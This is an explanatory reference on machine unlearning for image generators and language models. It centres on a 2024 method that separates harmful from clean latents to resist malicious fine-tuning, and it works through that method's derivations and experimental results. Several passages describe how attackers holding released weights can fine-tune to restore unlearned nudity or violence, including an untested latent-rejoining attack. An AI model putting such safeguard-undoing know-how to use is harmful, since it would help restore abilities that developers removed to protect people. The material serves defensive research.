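# Catastrophic forgetting as a defence: can separating harmful from safe representations stop a model relearning what it has unlearned?

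## What do unlearning, relearning and catastrophic forgetting mean?

Machine unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained AI model. Developers use it to delete private or copyrighted text from language models, and to stop image generators from producing nudity or violence. The removal often doesn't last, because a little more training can bring the ability back. Researchers call this relearning. Catastrophic forgetting is an older problem, in which a neural network loses its ability to do an earlier task when trained on a new one. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this forgetting as a defence against relearning, by training an image generator until its output for harmful prompts is far from its output for harmless ones.

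### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step the opposite way, over and over:

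$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, usually on far less data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Training fewer weights also reduces the computing resources needed to undo a safety measure.

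### Latents, representations and weights

Most image generators in this field are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, a family of models with public weights. A latent diffusion model has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. All the processing between the encoder and decoder is done on latents.

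During training, random noise $\epsilon$ blurs the latent $x_0$ of a real image to a degree that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from 1, where the latent is intact, down to 0, where only noise is left. A network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the image's caption, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, takes away some of the predicted noise at each of many steps under the guidance of the user's prompt, and decodes what remains. The noise equation also works backwards. At any step, the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ yields an estimate of the finished latent,

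$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and this estimate is what people mean when they speak of the latent that a model "predicts" for a prompt. The whole system can be fairly small. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives about 860 million weights for Stable Diffusion's noise-predicting network and 123 million for the part that encodes the text.

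A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector for every token before the last layer turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Those intermediate vectors are the model's hidden representations. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compares whole passages by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in each passage and scaling the average to length one. The angle between two such averages measures how differently the model encodes the two passages. Researchers call the representations of harmful and harmless text entangled when they overlap.

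The literature uses the word "distance" for latents, representations and weights, which makes them easy to confuse. A distance between latents or representations usually compares two inputs inside one model, such as a violent prompt and a landscape prompt, whereas a distance between weights compares two models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, discusses $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2$, the straight-line distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning. Neither kind of distance determines the other. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the network's computation and the distance between every pair of inputs unchanged.

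The predicted latent only has to pass through the decoder to become the picture. A hidden representation comes from the middle of the computation, so the layers after it can amplify or cancel a shift in it.

### Unlearning and relearning

An unlearning method starts with harmful data, which represent what the model should lose, and clean data, which represent what it should keep. Papers on language models call these the forget set and the retain set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as erasing the influence of the forget set while preserving the model's usefulness elsewhere. The ideal result would be the model that training on the clean data alone would have produced. Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request is impractical, so practical methods try to approximate that result by modifying the existing weights.

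Gradient ascent is the simplest shortcut. It takes the update rule for training and flips the sign, so that each step makes the model worse at reproducing the harmful data:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)$$

This has an obvious hazard. A language model's loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping place, and the weights it spoils also serve the clean data. The usual remedy adds a second term. In the version that Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, set out, the model minimises

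$$-L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the clean data get. The remedy is only partial. In the experiments of *UNO* (2025), generative models still lost data they were supposed to keep when ascent on the one set alternated with descent on the other.

A deeper difficulty is that the loss measures only the model's output. A high loss on harmful text may mean that the knowledge has gone, or that the model has stopped producing it but kept much of the machinery for doing so. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods do not guarantee complete removal.

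Relearning can expose the difference between knowledge that has been removed from a model and knowledge that is only suppressed, but testing for it takes care. A model that recites facts after being fine-tuned on them may simply have learned them afresh. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by using a design from earlier work by Deeb and Roger. The experimenters unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune the model on 80 per cent of them, and test it on the other 20 per cent. They choose the split so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other. If accuracy on the 20 per cent rises, fine-tuning has most likely revived knowledge that was still in the weights.

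### Catastrophic forgetting

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen discovered catastrophic forgetting in 1989, while using small networks as models of human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a network on the seventeen sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the seventeen sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of this new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. Five rounds later it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got every old sum wrong. People who learn one list and then another also forget some of the first, but they do so gradually.

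Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task also disturbs the old one. French describes learning as a search for a set of weights that lets the network perform the task. Training on a new task moves the network to a different set, and nothing in the procedure requires that set to suit the old task. For some sets of weights, even a tiny change wrecks earlier learning.

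How complete the loss is depends on the test. McCloskey and Cohen checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French also reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. They often found that a network that no longer gave any right answers could recover them very quickly. Later work found cases in which the network had lost more.

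Almost everyone has treated catastrophic forgetting as a fault. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) presents it as the most striking sign that deep networks, unlike people, can hardly learn one thing after another. Researchers have tried to prevent it by penalising changes to important weights and by mixing old examples into the new training data. Some have also made use of it. Tang and Khanna list fine-tuning a model on clean data alone, and relying on forgetting to remove the unwanted knowledge, as a common baseline for unlearning. Pan and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that almost no work had put forgetting to positive use. The less familiar idea in the 2024 proposal was that forgetting could continue to protect a model after somebody else had taken over its training.

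### Who trains the model after release

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat in full. A defender can train a model in any way before publishing its weights, but can do nothing afterwards. Filters that screen prompts or pictures are of little use, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off. The attacker has the weights and controls all later training, including the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. Harmful fine-tuning means fine-tuning on harmful examples to restore or add harmful abilities.

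The attacker also needs the model to stay capable, because a model that accepts a dangerous request and answers with gibberish is useless. Zloczower and colleagues therefore track two losses. The harmful loss is low when the model fits harmful answers well, and the capability loss is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks. An attack succeeds only if both end up low, so the defender can win either by keeping the harmful loss high or by making the capability loss rise as the harmful loss falls.

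Other people fine-tune released models for innocent reasons, such as teaching an image generator to draw a particular face or imitate an art style missing from its training data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that this can accidentally restore harmful behaviour that the model had unlearned, even when all the pictures used for fine-tuning are harmless.

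Resistance to benign fine-tuning is no evidence of resistance to attack. A harmless user supplies no harmful examples and stops when the face looks right, while an attacker supplies as many as are useful and can keep trying new settings until the harm returns. If unlearned material reappears after fine-tuning on harmless data, which do not contain it, it was probably never gone. But even a model that had never seen the material would learn some of it from harmful data. For attacks, Dorna and colleagues therefore test whether the unlearned model recovers the material faster than a model trained without the harmful data learns it.

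### The measures

The main measure of harm for image generators is the inappropriate rate (IP), which comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). A model generates images from a list of risky prompts, and two automatic detectors check each image, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for other harmful content. IP is the share of images flagged by at least one detector, so a lower score is safer. Q16 is conservative and flags some unobjectionable images, so even a perfectly safe model might not score zero.

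Researchers measure image quality separately, usually with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network computes features for each picture in a large batch of generated images and in a batch of real ones, and FID compares the mean and spread of the features in the two batches. A lower FID is better. FID does not measure the distance between harmful and clean data.

For language models the measure that recurs most is extraction strength (ES), which records how much of a memorised answer a tester has to give away before the model completes the rest word for word. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines $k^*$ as the smallest number of opening tokens that suffices for an answer of $T$ tokens, which makes the score

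$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}$$

If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, ES is 0.7. If the question alone is enough, ES is 1, and if no opening works, it is 0. Dorna and colleagues compared twelve measures of unlearning and found ES the most reliable overall. Its weakness is that it requires an exact match, so a model that gives the whole answer and then adds one stray token scores 0, as if it had forgotten everything.

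On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, Tang and Khanna measured an ES of 0.890 for a three-billion-weight Llama model before any unlearning. Chen and colleagues report 0.064 for a reference model of the same size trained without the authors in question. Good unlearning should bring the ES close to 0.064, and going lower has no particular merit.

General-ability tests measure how well a model keeps its other abilities after unlearning. The most common is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. TOFU has its own score, model utility, and some researchers also record the prediction loss on Wikipedia text. Measures of harm need a test of this kind beside them, because a wrecked model also produces no recognisable nudity and recites no memorised text. In Chen and colleagues' results for gradient ascent on a one-billion-weight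 Llama model, model utility was 0.199, against 0.596 for the reference model. ES fell to 0.086, close to the reference model's 0.064, which on its own would look like nearly perfect forgetting.

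## How would forgetting keep harmful images from being relearned?

Pan and colleagues treat generating clean images and generating harmful images as two tasks that compete for the same weights. They use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for three claims about how this competition could protect a released model. The claims rest on different assumptions, and any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

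### The argument

While the defender is still training the model, its ability to draw harmful images should fade. The defender keeps training it on clean images and gradually moves its output for harmful prompts somewhere else, until harmful generation becomes "an outdated and forgotten task". This is a claim about unlearning, and forgetting is a slightly odd name for it. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, the old sums dropped out of the training data, and the network lost them as a side effect of learning new ones. Pan and colleagues keep the harmful prompts in the training data and attach wrong answers to them. Catastrophic forgetting isn't needed to explain why the model then stops giving the original answers, just as it isn't needed to explain why a network trained to answer 7 to 2+1 stops answering 3.

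Catastrophic forgetting does not show that harmful images would be hard to relearn. Pan and colleagues infer that they would be, because if the model's output for harmful prompts is now far from any real harmful image, an attacker who fine-tunes the public model on real ones is teaching it a new task. The defence depends on that inference, but forgetting is the loss of an old task during new training, and the new task can still be easy to learn. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it the same digits with the pixels shuffled. With plain gradient descent, it learned the shuffled version quickly and lost the first one. Li and colleagues likewise object that an attacker can treat the recovery of harmful output as a new learning task, and that pretrained diffusion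 models are good at learning new tasks from a few examples. People routinely teach these models a stranger's face from a handful of photographs.

Finally, harmful fine-tuning should damage clean images too. This is catastrophic forgetting in its ordinary sense, with clean generation now the old task and harmful generation the new one. Pan and colleagues support this with a small drop in image-quality scores after harmful fine-tuning, and they assume that more distance between the two kinds of data means more forgetting. Even a large drop might not deter an attacker who only wants harmful images. An attacker who wants both kinds can mix clean images in with the harmful ones, since, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues note, forgetting does not occur when training interleaves the tasks. The attacker doesn't need to collect clean photographs to do this. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*,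 preserved a generator's other abilities by training it on samples it had generated beforehand.

The claim that harmful fine-tuning is hard also involves a substitution. The distance that matters to it runs from the model's output for harmful prompts, $M$, to real harmful images, $H$. The distance that Pan and colleagues increase runs from $M$ to clean images, $C$. They justify the switch by pointing out that real clean and real harmful images overlap. For any ordinary distance $d$, the triangle inequality gives

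$$d(M,H) \ge d(M,C) - d(C,H)$$

so the substitute works as long as $d(C,H)$ is small. If clean and harmful images are 10 units apart and the model's output is 12 units from the clean ones, it could still be only 2 units from the harmful ones. The argument therefore needs real harmful and clean images to be close together, the very closeness that makes it hard to remove one without hurting the other. It is also unclear why the defender should need a substitute at all. The training set contains harmful images, so the defender could measure the distance to them directly.

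### From the objective to a loss

Let $D_c$ be the clean data and $D_f$ the harmful data, the data to forget. The defender looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_c) + \lambda\, D\big(p(D_c\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(D_f\mid\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the weights given the clean data, and it is high for a model that generates clean images well. In the second term, $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's representations of clean and harmful data, and $\lambda$ sets how much their separation counts. Pan and colleagues do not commit to a particular divergence.

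They expand the first term with a step that goes back to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who used it to prevent forgetting. Heng and Soh had already turned it round to cause forgetting. Written out in full, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_c,D_f) = \log p(D_f\mid\theta,D_c) + \log p(\theta\mid D_c) - \log p(D_f\mid D_c)$$

The last term does not involve the weights, so it is a constant $C$ as far as training is concerned. The step then needs an assumption: once the weights are known, the clean data carry no further information about the harmful data, so that $p(D_f\mid\theta,D_c)$ equals $p(D_f\mid\theta)$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues openly assume that their data consist of two independent parts. Pan and colleagues rely on independence without mentioning it. In the conditional form given here the assumption is mild. To assume that clean and harmful images had nothing to do with each other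 would be far stronger, and would sit badly with the overlap that justified the substitute distance, but the derivation can do without it. Rearranging gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_c) = -\log p(D_f\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_c,D_f) + C$$

Pan and colleagues derive two goals from this equation. The defender should make the harmful data less likely under the model and keep the weights plausible for the data as a whole. In practice, the second goal means preserving what the original model could do.

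There is a catch, which they don't discuss. If one applies Bayes' rule to $\log p(\theta\mid D_c,D_f)$ as well, it turns out to contain $+\log p(D_f\mid\theta)$, and this cancels the first term exactly. So the equation by itself exerts no pressure against harmful images. It describes a model that has learned from clean data only, which is the usual ideal of unlearning. The pressure arises when an approximation takes the place of the second term. Heng and Soh use the penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues invented, which holds each weight near its original value, and holds it more firmly the more the original model's output depends on it. They then add replay of clean data, because without it the model gradually lost the images it was supposed to keep. Pan and colleagues drop the penalty and rely on replay alone. With $x$ for an image and $y$ for its prompt, the loss they minimise is

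$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_c\mid\theta,y_c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_f\mid\theta,y_f)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{con}}$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss that stands in for the divergence. This loss actively rewards the model for being bad at harmful images, and a model trained on clean data alone would have had no such incentive. The Bayes step is a motivation for the loss and not a proof of it.

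### New targets for harmful prompts

The middle term of the loss amounts to gradient ascent on the harmful data. Heng and Soh tried something similar to make a small generator of handwritten digits forget the digit 0. It kept generating zeros, and its other digits got worse. This is partly because generators of this kind compute only a lower bound on an image's likelihood, and lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood.

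They got round this by training in the normal direction towards a substitute target, for instance by pairing the label "0" with images of pure random noise. In the ideal case, where the original model fits the real images perfectly and the retrained model fits the substitutes perfectly, they prove that the average log-likelihood of the forgotten images falls by exactly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

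the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution $p$ of the real images to the distribution $q$ of the substitutes. The more the substitute differs from the real thing, the lower the likelihood. With noise as the substitute, the digit generator lost its zeros and kept the rest.

Pan and colleagues also displace the target, in two alternative ways. Latent transformation works on the finished latent that the model predicts for a harmful prompt, $\hat x_0$, and moves it:

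$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow R\,\hat x_0 + b$$

Here $R$ is a matrix that can rotate or stretch the latent, and $b$ is a shift. The model then learns to aim for the new position. Pan and colleagues write only that $R$ and $b$ "could be randomly chosen from 0". They don't specify how large $R$ and $b$ should be or whether they stay the same throughout training.

The omission matters because $R$ determines whether the model still needs to know about the harmful picture. If $R$ is zero, every harmful prompt gets the same target $b$, and the model can hit it without knowing anything about the picture. If $R$ is fixed and invertible, the target contains the same information as the picture's latent. For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the two-number latent $(2,1)$ to $(-1,2)$, and a shift by $(3,0)$ then moves it to $(2,2)$. Undoing the shift and then the turn recovers $(2,1)$. A model that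 reaches such targets accurately must still, in effect, work out the picture it was supposed to forget.

Noise guidance leaves the latent alone and alters the training noise, which ordinarily has a mean of 0. For harmful images, Pan and colleagues draw the noise from $N(\mu, I)$ instead, with a mean $\mu$ of −1 or one that changes during training with the centre of the image latents. The model still has to predict the noise, so with a mean of −1 it learns to expect noise that is on average one unit too low whenever the prompt is harmful. When somebody later asks for a harmful picture, generation starts from ordinary noise, and the model removes the wrong amount. By the formula for the predicted latent, an error of $\delta$ in the predicted noise moves the estimate by

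$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\delta$$

The estimate moves by as much as the error at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, and by three times the error at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.1$, where the latent is mostly noise.

Both variants use the ordinary noise and loss for clean images. Training mixes these images in with a certain probability, and this clean-data replay is meant to preserve the model's clean output while its harmful output shifts away.

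Pan and colleagues train the model for 200 gradient updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with one image per update, which takes about an hour on a single RTX 3090 GPU. The contrastive loss has a weight $\lambda$ of $5\times10^{-5}$, and within it the inner weight is 1 and the margin is 0. The clean images come from captions in LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, and the harmful ones from prompts written by the language model Mistral 7B. They apply the method either to an untreated Stable Diffusion model, which they call safety alignment, or to one already treated with an earlier unlearning method, which they call safety reinforcement. Their standard attack then fine-tunes the resulting model on harmful images for 20 steps, a tenth as many as the defence used.

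### The contrastive loss by hand

Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. In the classic version by Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, a dissimilar pair at distance $d$ adds

$$\tfrac12\,\max(0,\; m-d)^2$$

to the loss. They compare it to a spring that pushes two points apart until they reach the margin $m$ and then goes slack. Beyond the margin the pair adds nothing, and the loss cannot fall below zero.

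Pan and colleagues use a different form. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the latents that the model predicts for $N$ harmful prompts, $h$ the centre of the harmful latents and $c$ the centre of the clean ones. If the norms in their formula stand for squared distances, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i-h\rVert^2 - w\,\max\big(0,\;\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2-l\big)\Big)$$

with inner weight $w$ and margin $l$. It appears to do two jobs, pulling the harmful latents into a tight cluster and pushing them away from the clean centre. With the published settings it does only the second. Pan and colleagues do not work this out, and the derivation that follows is this reference's own.

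Set $l=0$ and $w=1$. A squared distance is never negative, so the maximum has no effect and

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_i \lVert x_i-h\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert x_i-c\rVert^2$$

Now split each $x_i-c$ into $(x_i-h)+(h-c)$ and multiply out:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-c\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert x_i-h\rVert^2 + 2\,(h-c)\cdot\sum_i (x_i-h) + N\lVert h-c\rVert^2$$

If $h$ is the mean of the same $N$ latents, the deviations $x_i-h$ add up to zero and the middle term vanishes. The sum of squared distances to $h$ then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

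$$L_{\text{con}} = -N\,\lVert h-c\rVert^2$$

A two-dimensional example confirms it. Put the clean centre at $(0,0)$ and three harmful latents at $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(2,3)$, so that their centre is $(2,1)$. The squared distances to the harmful centre are 2, 2 and 4, and those to the clean centre are 1, 9 and 13. The loss is $8-23=-15$, and the short formula gives $-3\times5=-15$. Moving the points around shows what the loss responds to:

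| Harmful latents | Harmful centre | Sum of squares to harmful centre | Sum of squares to clean centre | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (3,0), (2,3) | (2,1) | 8 | 23 | −15 |
| all three at (2,1) | (2,1) | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| (0,−1), (4,−1), (2,5) | (2,1) | 32 | 47 | −15 |
| (3,1), (5,1), (4,4) | (4,2) | 8 | 68 | −60 |

Doubling the distance between the centres makes the loss four times as negative, but doubling the cluster's width or collapsing it to a single point doesn't change the loss.

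So the loss does not tighten the harmful cluster, although one of its terms appears to. For a general inner weight $w$, the loss is $(1-w)S - wN\lVert h-c\rVert^2$, where $S$ is the sum of squared distances to the harmful centre. Minimising it tightens the cluster if $w$ is below 1 and spreads it out if $w$ is above 1. Pan and colleagues set $w = 1$, where the two effects cancel.

The loss also has no lower limit. Its gradient pushes every harmful latent in the same direction, from the clean centre towards the harmful one, with a strength of $2\lVert h-c\rVert$ that grows as the centres move apart. A positive margin would not help, because it works the opposite way to the margin used by Hadsell and colleagues. It would stop pushing the latents closest to the clean centre, which overlap most with clean data, and keep pushing those that had already moved away.

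Training uses a single image at a time, and the centre of a single latent is the latent itself, so the harmful centre presumably comes from a wider set of latents. If that centre stays fixed during an update, the loss for one latent $x$ is $-2\,x\cdot(h-c)$ plus a constant. This loss is linear in $x$, so it has no minimum, and the push on the latent is the same as before.

In practice, other things limit the drift: the small number of updates, the low learning rate, the replay of clean images and the small $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ limits it less than its size suggests if the code sums the distance over the whole latent and averages the noise error, as is common. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) gives 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, as a typical size for a compressed image. Two centres that differ by 1 in each number have a squared distance of 16,384, which becomes about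 0.8 when multiplied by $\lambda = 5\times10^{-5}$. A model that predicted no noise at all would have an average squared error of 1 per number, so the contrastive term is not negligible in comparison.

The original objective called for a divergence between two distributions, and the worked loss contains only the distance between their centres. The two are related but not the same. For two Gaussian clouds with an equal spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL divergence is

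$$\frac{\lVert h-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If both the distance and the spread double, the clouds overlap as much as before, even though the contrastive loss improves fourfold.

### Output latents and internal activations

Pan and colleagues say their method separates clean and harmful data in the latent space. Schaerf lists several things that "latent space" can mean in a diffusion model: the initial noise, the encoded text, the compressed image, and the activations of each layer of the noise-predicting network, which change at every step of generation. The contrastive loss acts on the compressed image that the model predicts for a prompt just before decoding.

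The distance between two compressed images, or latents, is a doubtful guide to how much their content differs. Schaerf tested whether nearby points in the latent space yield pictures that people find similar, and found that the space is not organised that way. She compares decoding from it to decompressing a JPEG file. A large distance between two predicted latents could come from a change of colour or brightness as easily as from a change of subject.

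The network's internal activations carry more of the picture's meaning. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), the activations at the network's narrowest point determine most of the picture's high-level content, and adding the right vector to them gives a face a smile. These activations do not fully determine the picture. Schaerf copied activations, layer by layer, from one image's generation into another's, and found that some layers governed composition, others content and others surface detail. Their positions varied between models. The most important layers lie before the narrowest point in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and at or just after it in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. A defender who wanted to separate harmful from safe activations would therefore have to find the right layers for each model.

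Because the contrastive loss is computed from the network's output, it can have the same value whether the network's knowledge of nudity is gone or only hidden. Suppose a network processes a prompt for a nude as before, except that its last layer adds a large fixed offset to the output whenever the internal activations for nudity are high. The offset can move the harmful centre as far away as the defender likes, and the loss falls accordingly. The knowledge remains intact, and the defence depends on it, because those activations trigger the offset. An attacker would only have to train the offset away. Pan and colleagues report no measurements of internal activations, so we can't tell how close their models come to this extreme.

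### The missing fine-tuning step

Every equation so far concerns $\theta$, the weights that the defender releases, but the attacker's training on harmful images changes them to $\theta'$. A derivation showing that the attack is difficult would have to connect the harm at $\theta'$ with something the defender controls at $\theta$, and $\theta'$ doesn't appear in the objective, the Bayes step or the contrastive loss. Heng and Soh's theorem doesn't make this connection either, since it only compares the model before and after unlearning. The case for resistance therefore rests on experiments. Pan and colleagues saw little recovery after a short attack, but Li and colleagues later saw harmful output rise even after harmless fine-tuning.

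Li and colleagues suspect that the same omission explains why unlearning methods in general are fragile: the methods suppress harm at the current weights and ignore the nearby weights that fine-tuning may reach. Their own method, ResAlign, puts the missing step into the objective. Write $H(\theta)$ for how harmful the model is, $Q(\theta)$ for how much its clean output has changed, and $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$ for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The defender then minimises

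$$H(\theta) + \alpha\,Q(\theta) + \beta\,\big[H(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}) - H(\theta)\big]$$

The bracketed term measures how much harm fine-tuning brings back. Without it, the formula reduces to the usual unlearning objective, which rewards a model for being safe when it is released.

A toy calculation, again not from any of these papers, shows how little distance at release may say about the attack. Let a model have a single weight $v$ and produce the output $sv$, where $s$ is how sensitive the output is to the weight. The attacker wants the output to reach some harmful target and uses gradient descent on the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the target by

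$$1-2\eta s^2$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $s=1$, the factor is 0.8, and the attacker needs 11 steps to reduce a distance of 10 to less than 1. Doubling the starting distance to 20 adds only three steps in this model, because a larger error also produces a larger gradient. If the defender instead halves the sensitivity and leaves the distance at 10, the factor rises to 0.95 and the attack takes 45 steps. A real network is not linear, and pushing its output a long way may also reduce the sensitivity or destroy features that the attacker needs. Either effect would help the defence, but both depend on the network's inner workings, which the contrastive loss does not measure.

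Pan and colleagues name an attack they did not test, in which the attacker first brings the clean and harmful latents back together and then fine-tunes as usual. In the worked loss, the attacker only has to flip the sign and minimise $N\lVert h-c\rVert^2$. This is easier than the defender's problem because it has a minimum, where the centres meet. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning should already bring the latents partly back together, because it pulls the model's output towards real harmful images, which Pan and colleagues assume overlap with clean ones.

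## Did the method resist fine-tuning in tests?

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned their treated models on harmful images and saw almost no rise in harmful output. A year later, Li and colleagues retested the method by fine-tuning on only harmless images, and harmful output rose sharply. The treated models ended up less safe than the unlearned model they had started from. The two papers use different prompts, detectors and training images, so their scores are not directly comparable.

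### The original experiments

Most of the original tests used versions 1.4 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, and a smaller set used the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Pan and colleagues trained each model with one of their two variants, latent transformation or noise guidance, and generated images from 100 risky prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful images for 20 steps and generated images again. They also applied both variants to models already treated with ESD, an unlearning method from 2023 that trains the network to respond to an unwanted concept as if it were steering away from it. For sexual prompts, the inappropriate rate (IP) before and after the attack was:

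| Starting model | Without the method | Latent transformation | Noise guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| ESD (from version 1.4) | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.20 |

ESD is a better control than the untreated Stable Diffusion models because it has some safety to lose. The untreated models already draw sexual images on request, so fine-tuning has little to restore, and a small change in their IP is almost no evidence of how strong the attack was. The same 20 steps of fine-tuning raised ESD's IP from 0.25 to 0.34, while the ESD models with the extra treatment finished at 0.19 and 0.20. On prompts about violence, ESD's IP rose from 0.23 to 0.33, while that of the treated versions fell to 0.19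 and 0.21.

It would be odd if harmful fine-tuning made a model safer, and the falls are too small to show that it did. Pan and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough one is easy to work out. If each of the 100 prompts produced one image, an IP of 0.25 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{100}}\approx 0.043$$

and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.06. The drop from 0.25 to 0.20 for latent transformation on version 1.4 amounts to five images and could easily be luck. The gap between 0.34 for ESD and 0.19 or 0.20 for the treated models is more than twice the standard error, and a similar gap appeared for violence. So the extra treatment probably did help over 20 steps.

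It is harder to say how much harm the method prevented, because IP counts many images that people find harmless. Three people also judged the images. For the untreated version 1.4, they considered 2.3 per cent harmful before the attack and 4.7 per cent after it, while the detectors flagged 44 and 46 per cent. The raters' figures for the treated models stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 per cent. With 100 images and three raters, these figures rest on a handful of judgements. The raters found more harmful images from the untreated version 2.1, about 10 per cent both before and after the attack. With treatment, the share fell after the attack from 1.0 to 0.3 per cent for latent transformation and from 4.0 per cent to zero for noise guidance.

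When nobody attacks the model, the method is a fairly weak form of unlearning. On nudity prompts from I2P, a public list of prompts written by real users, noise guidance lowered the IP of version 1.4 from 0.35 to 0.21, while two settings of ESD lowered it to 0.16 and 0.08. Pan and colleagues noticed that the more explicit a prompt was, the less likely their models were to produce a harmful image. This makes sense, because the defence attaches new targets to explicit prompts written by a language model and may miss milder wording that leads to the same picture. On a wider sample of I2P prompts, a second detector gave noise guidance an average score of 0.2008, against 0.2015 for the untreated version 2.1. Pan and colleagues suspect that the detector is unreliable on these prompts, because many of them concern illegal subjects that it may not assess accurately.

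None of the experiments isolates the effect of the contrastive loss, which is supposed to create the protective distance. Pan and colleagues did not train a model with the displaced targets and clean replay but without that loss, and they did not report how far apart the clean and harmful latents were after training. Even if the treatment works over 20 steps, the displaced targets alone might be responsible.

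Pan and colleagues compared noise with a fixed mean against noise with a changing mean. Adding the changing-mean noise to ESD raised the second detector's score from 0.42 to 0.54, so the model was less safe before anyone attacked it. They guess that random changes to the weights undermined what ESD had achieved.

### A stronger version and a longer attack

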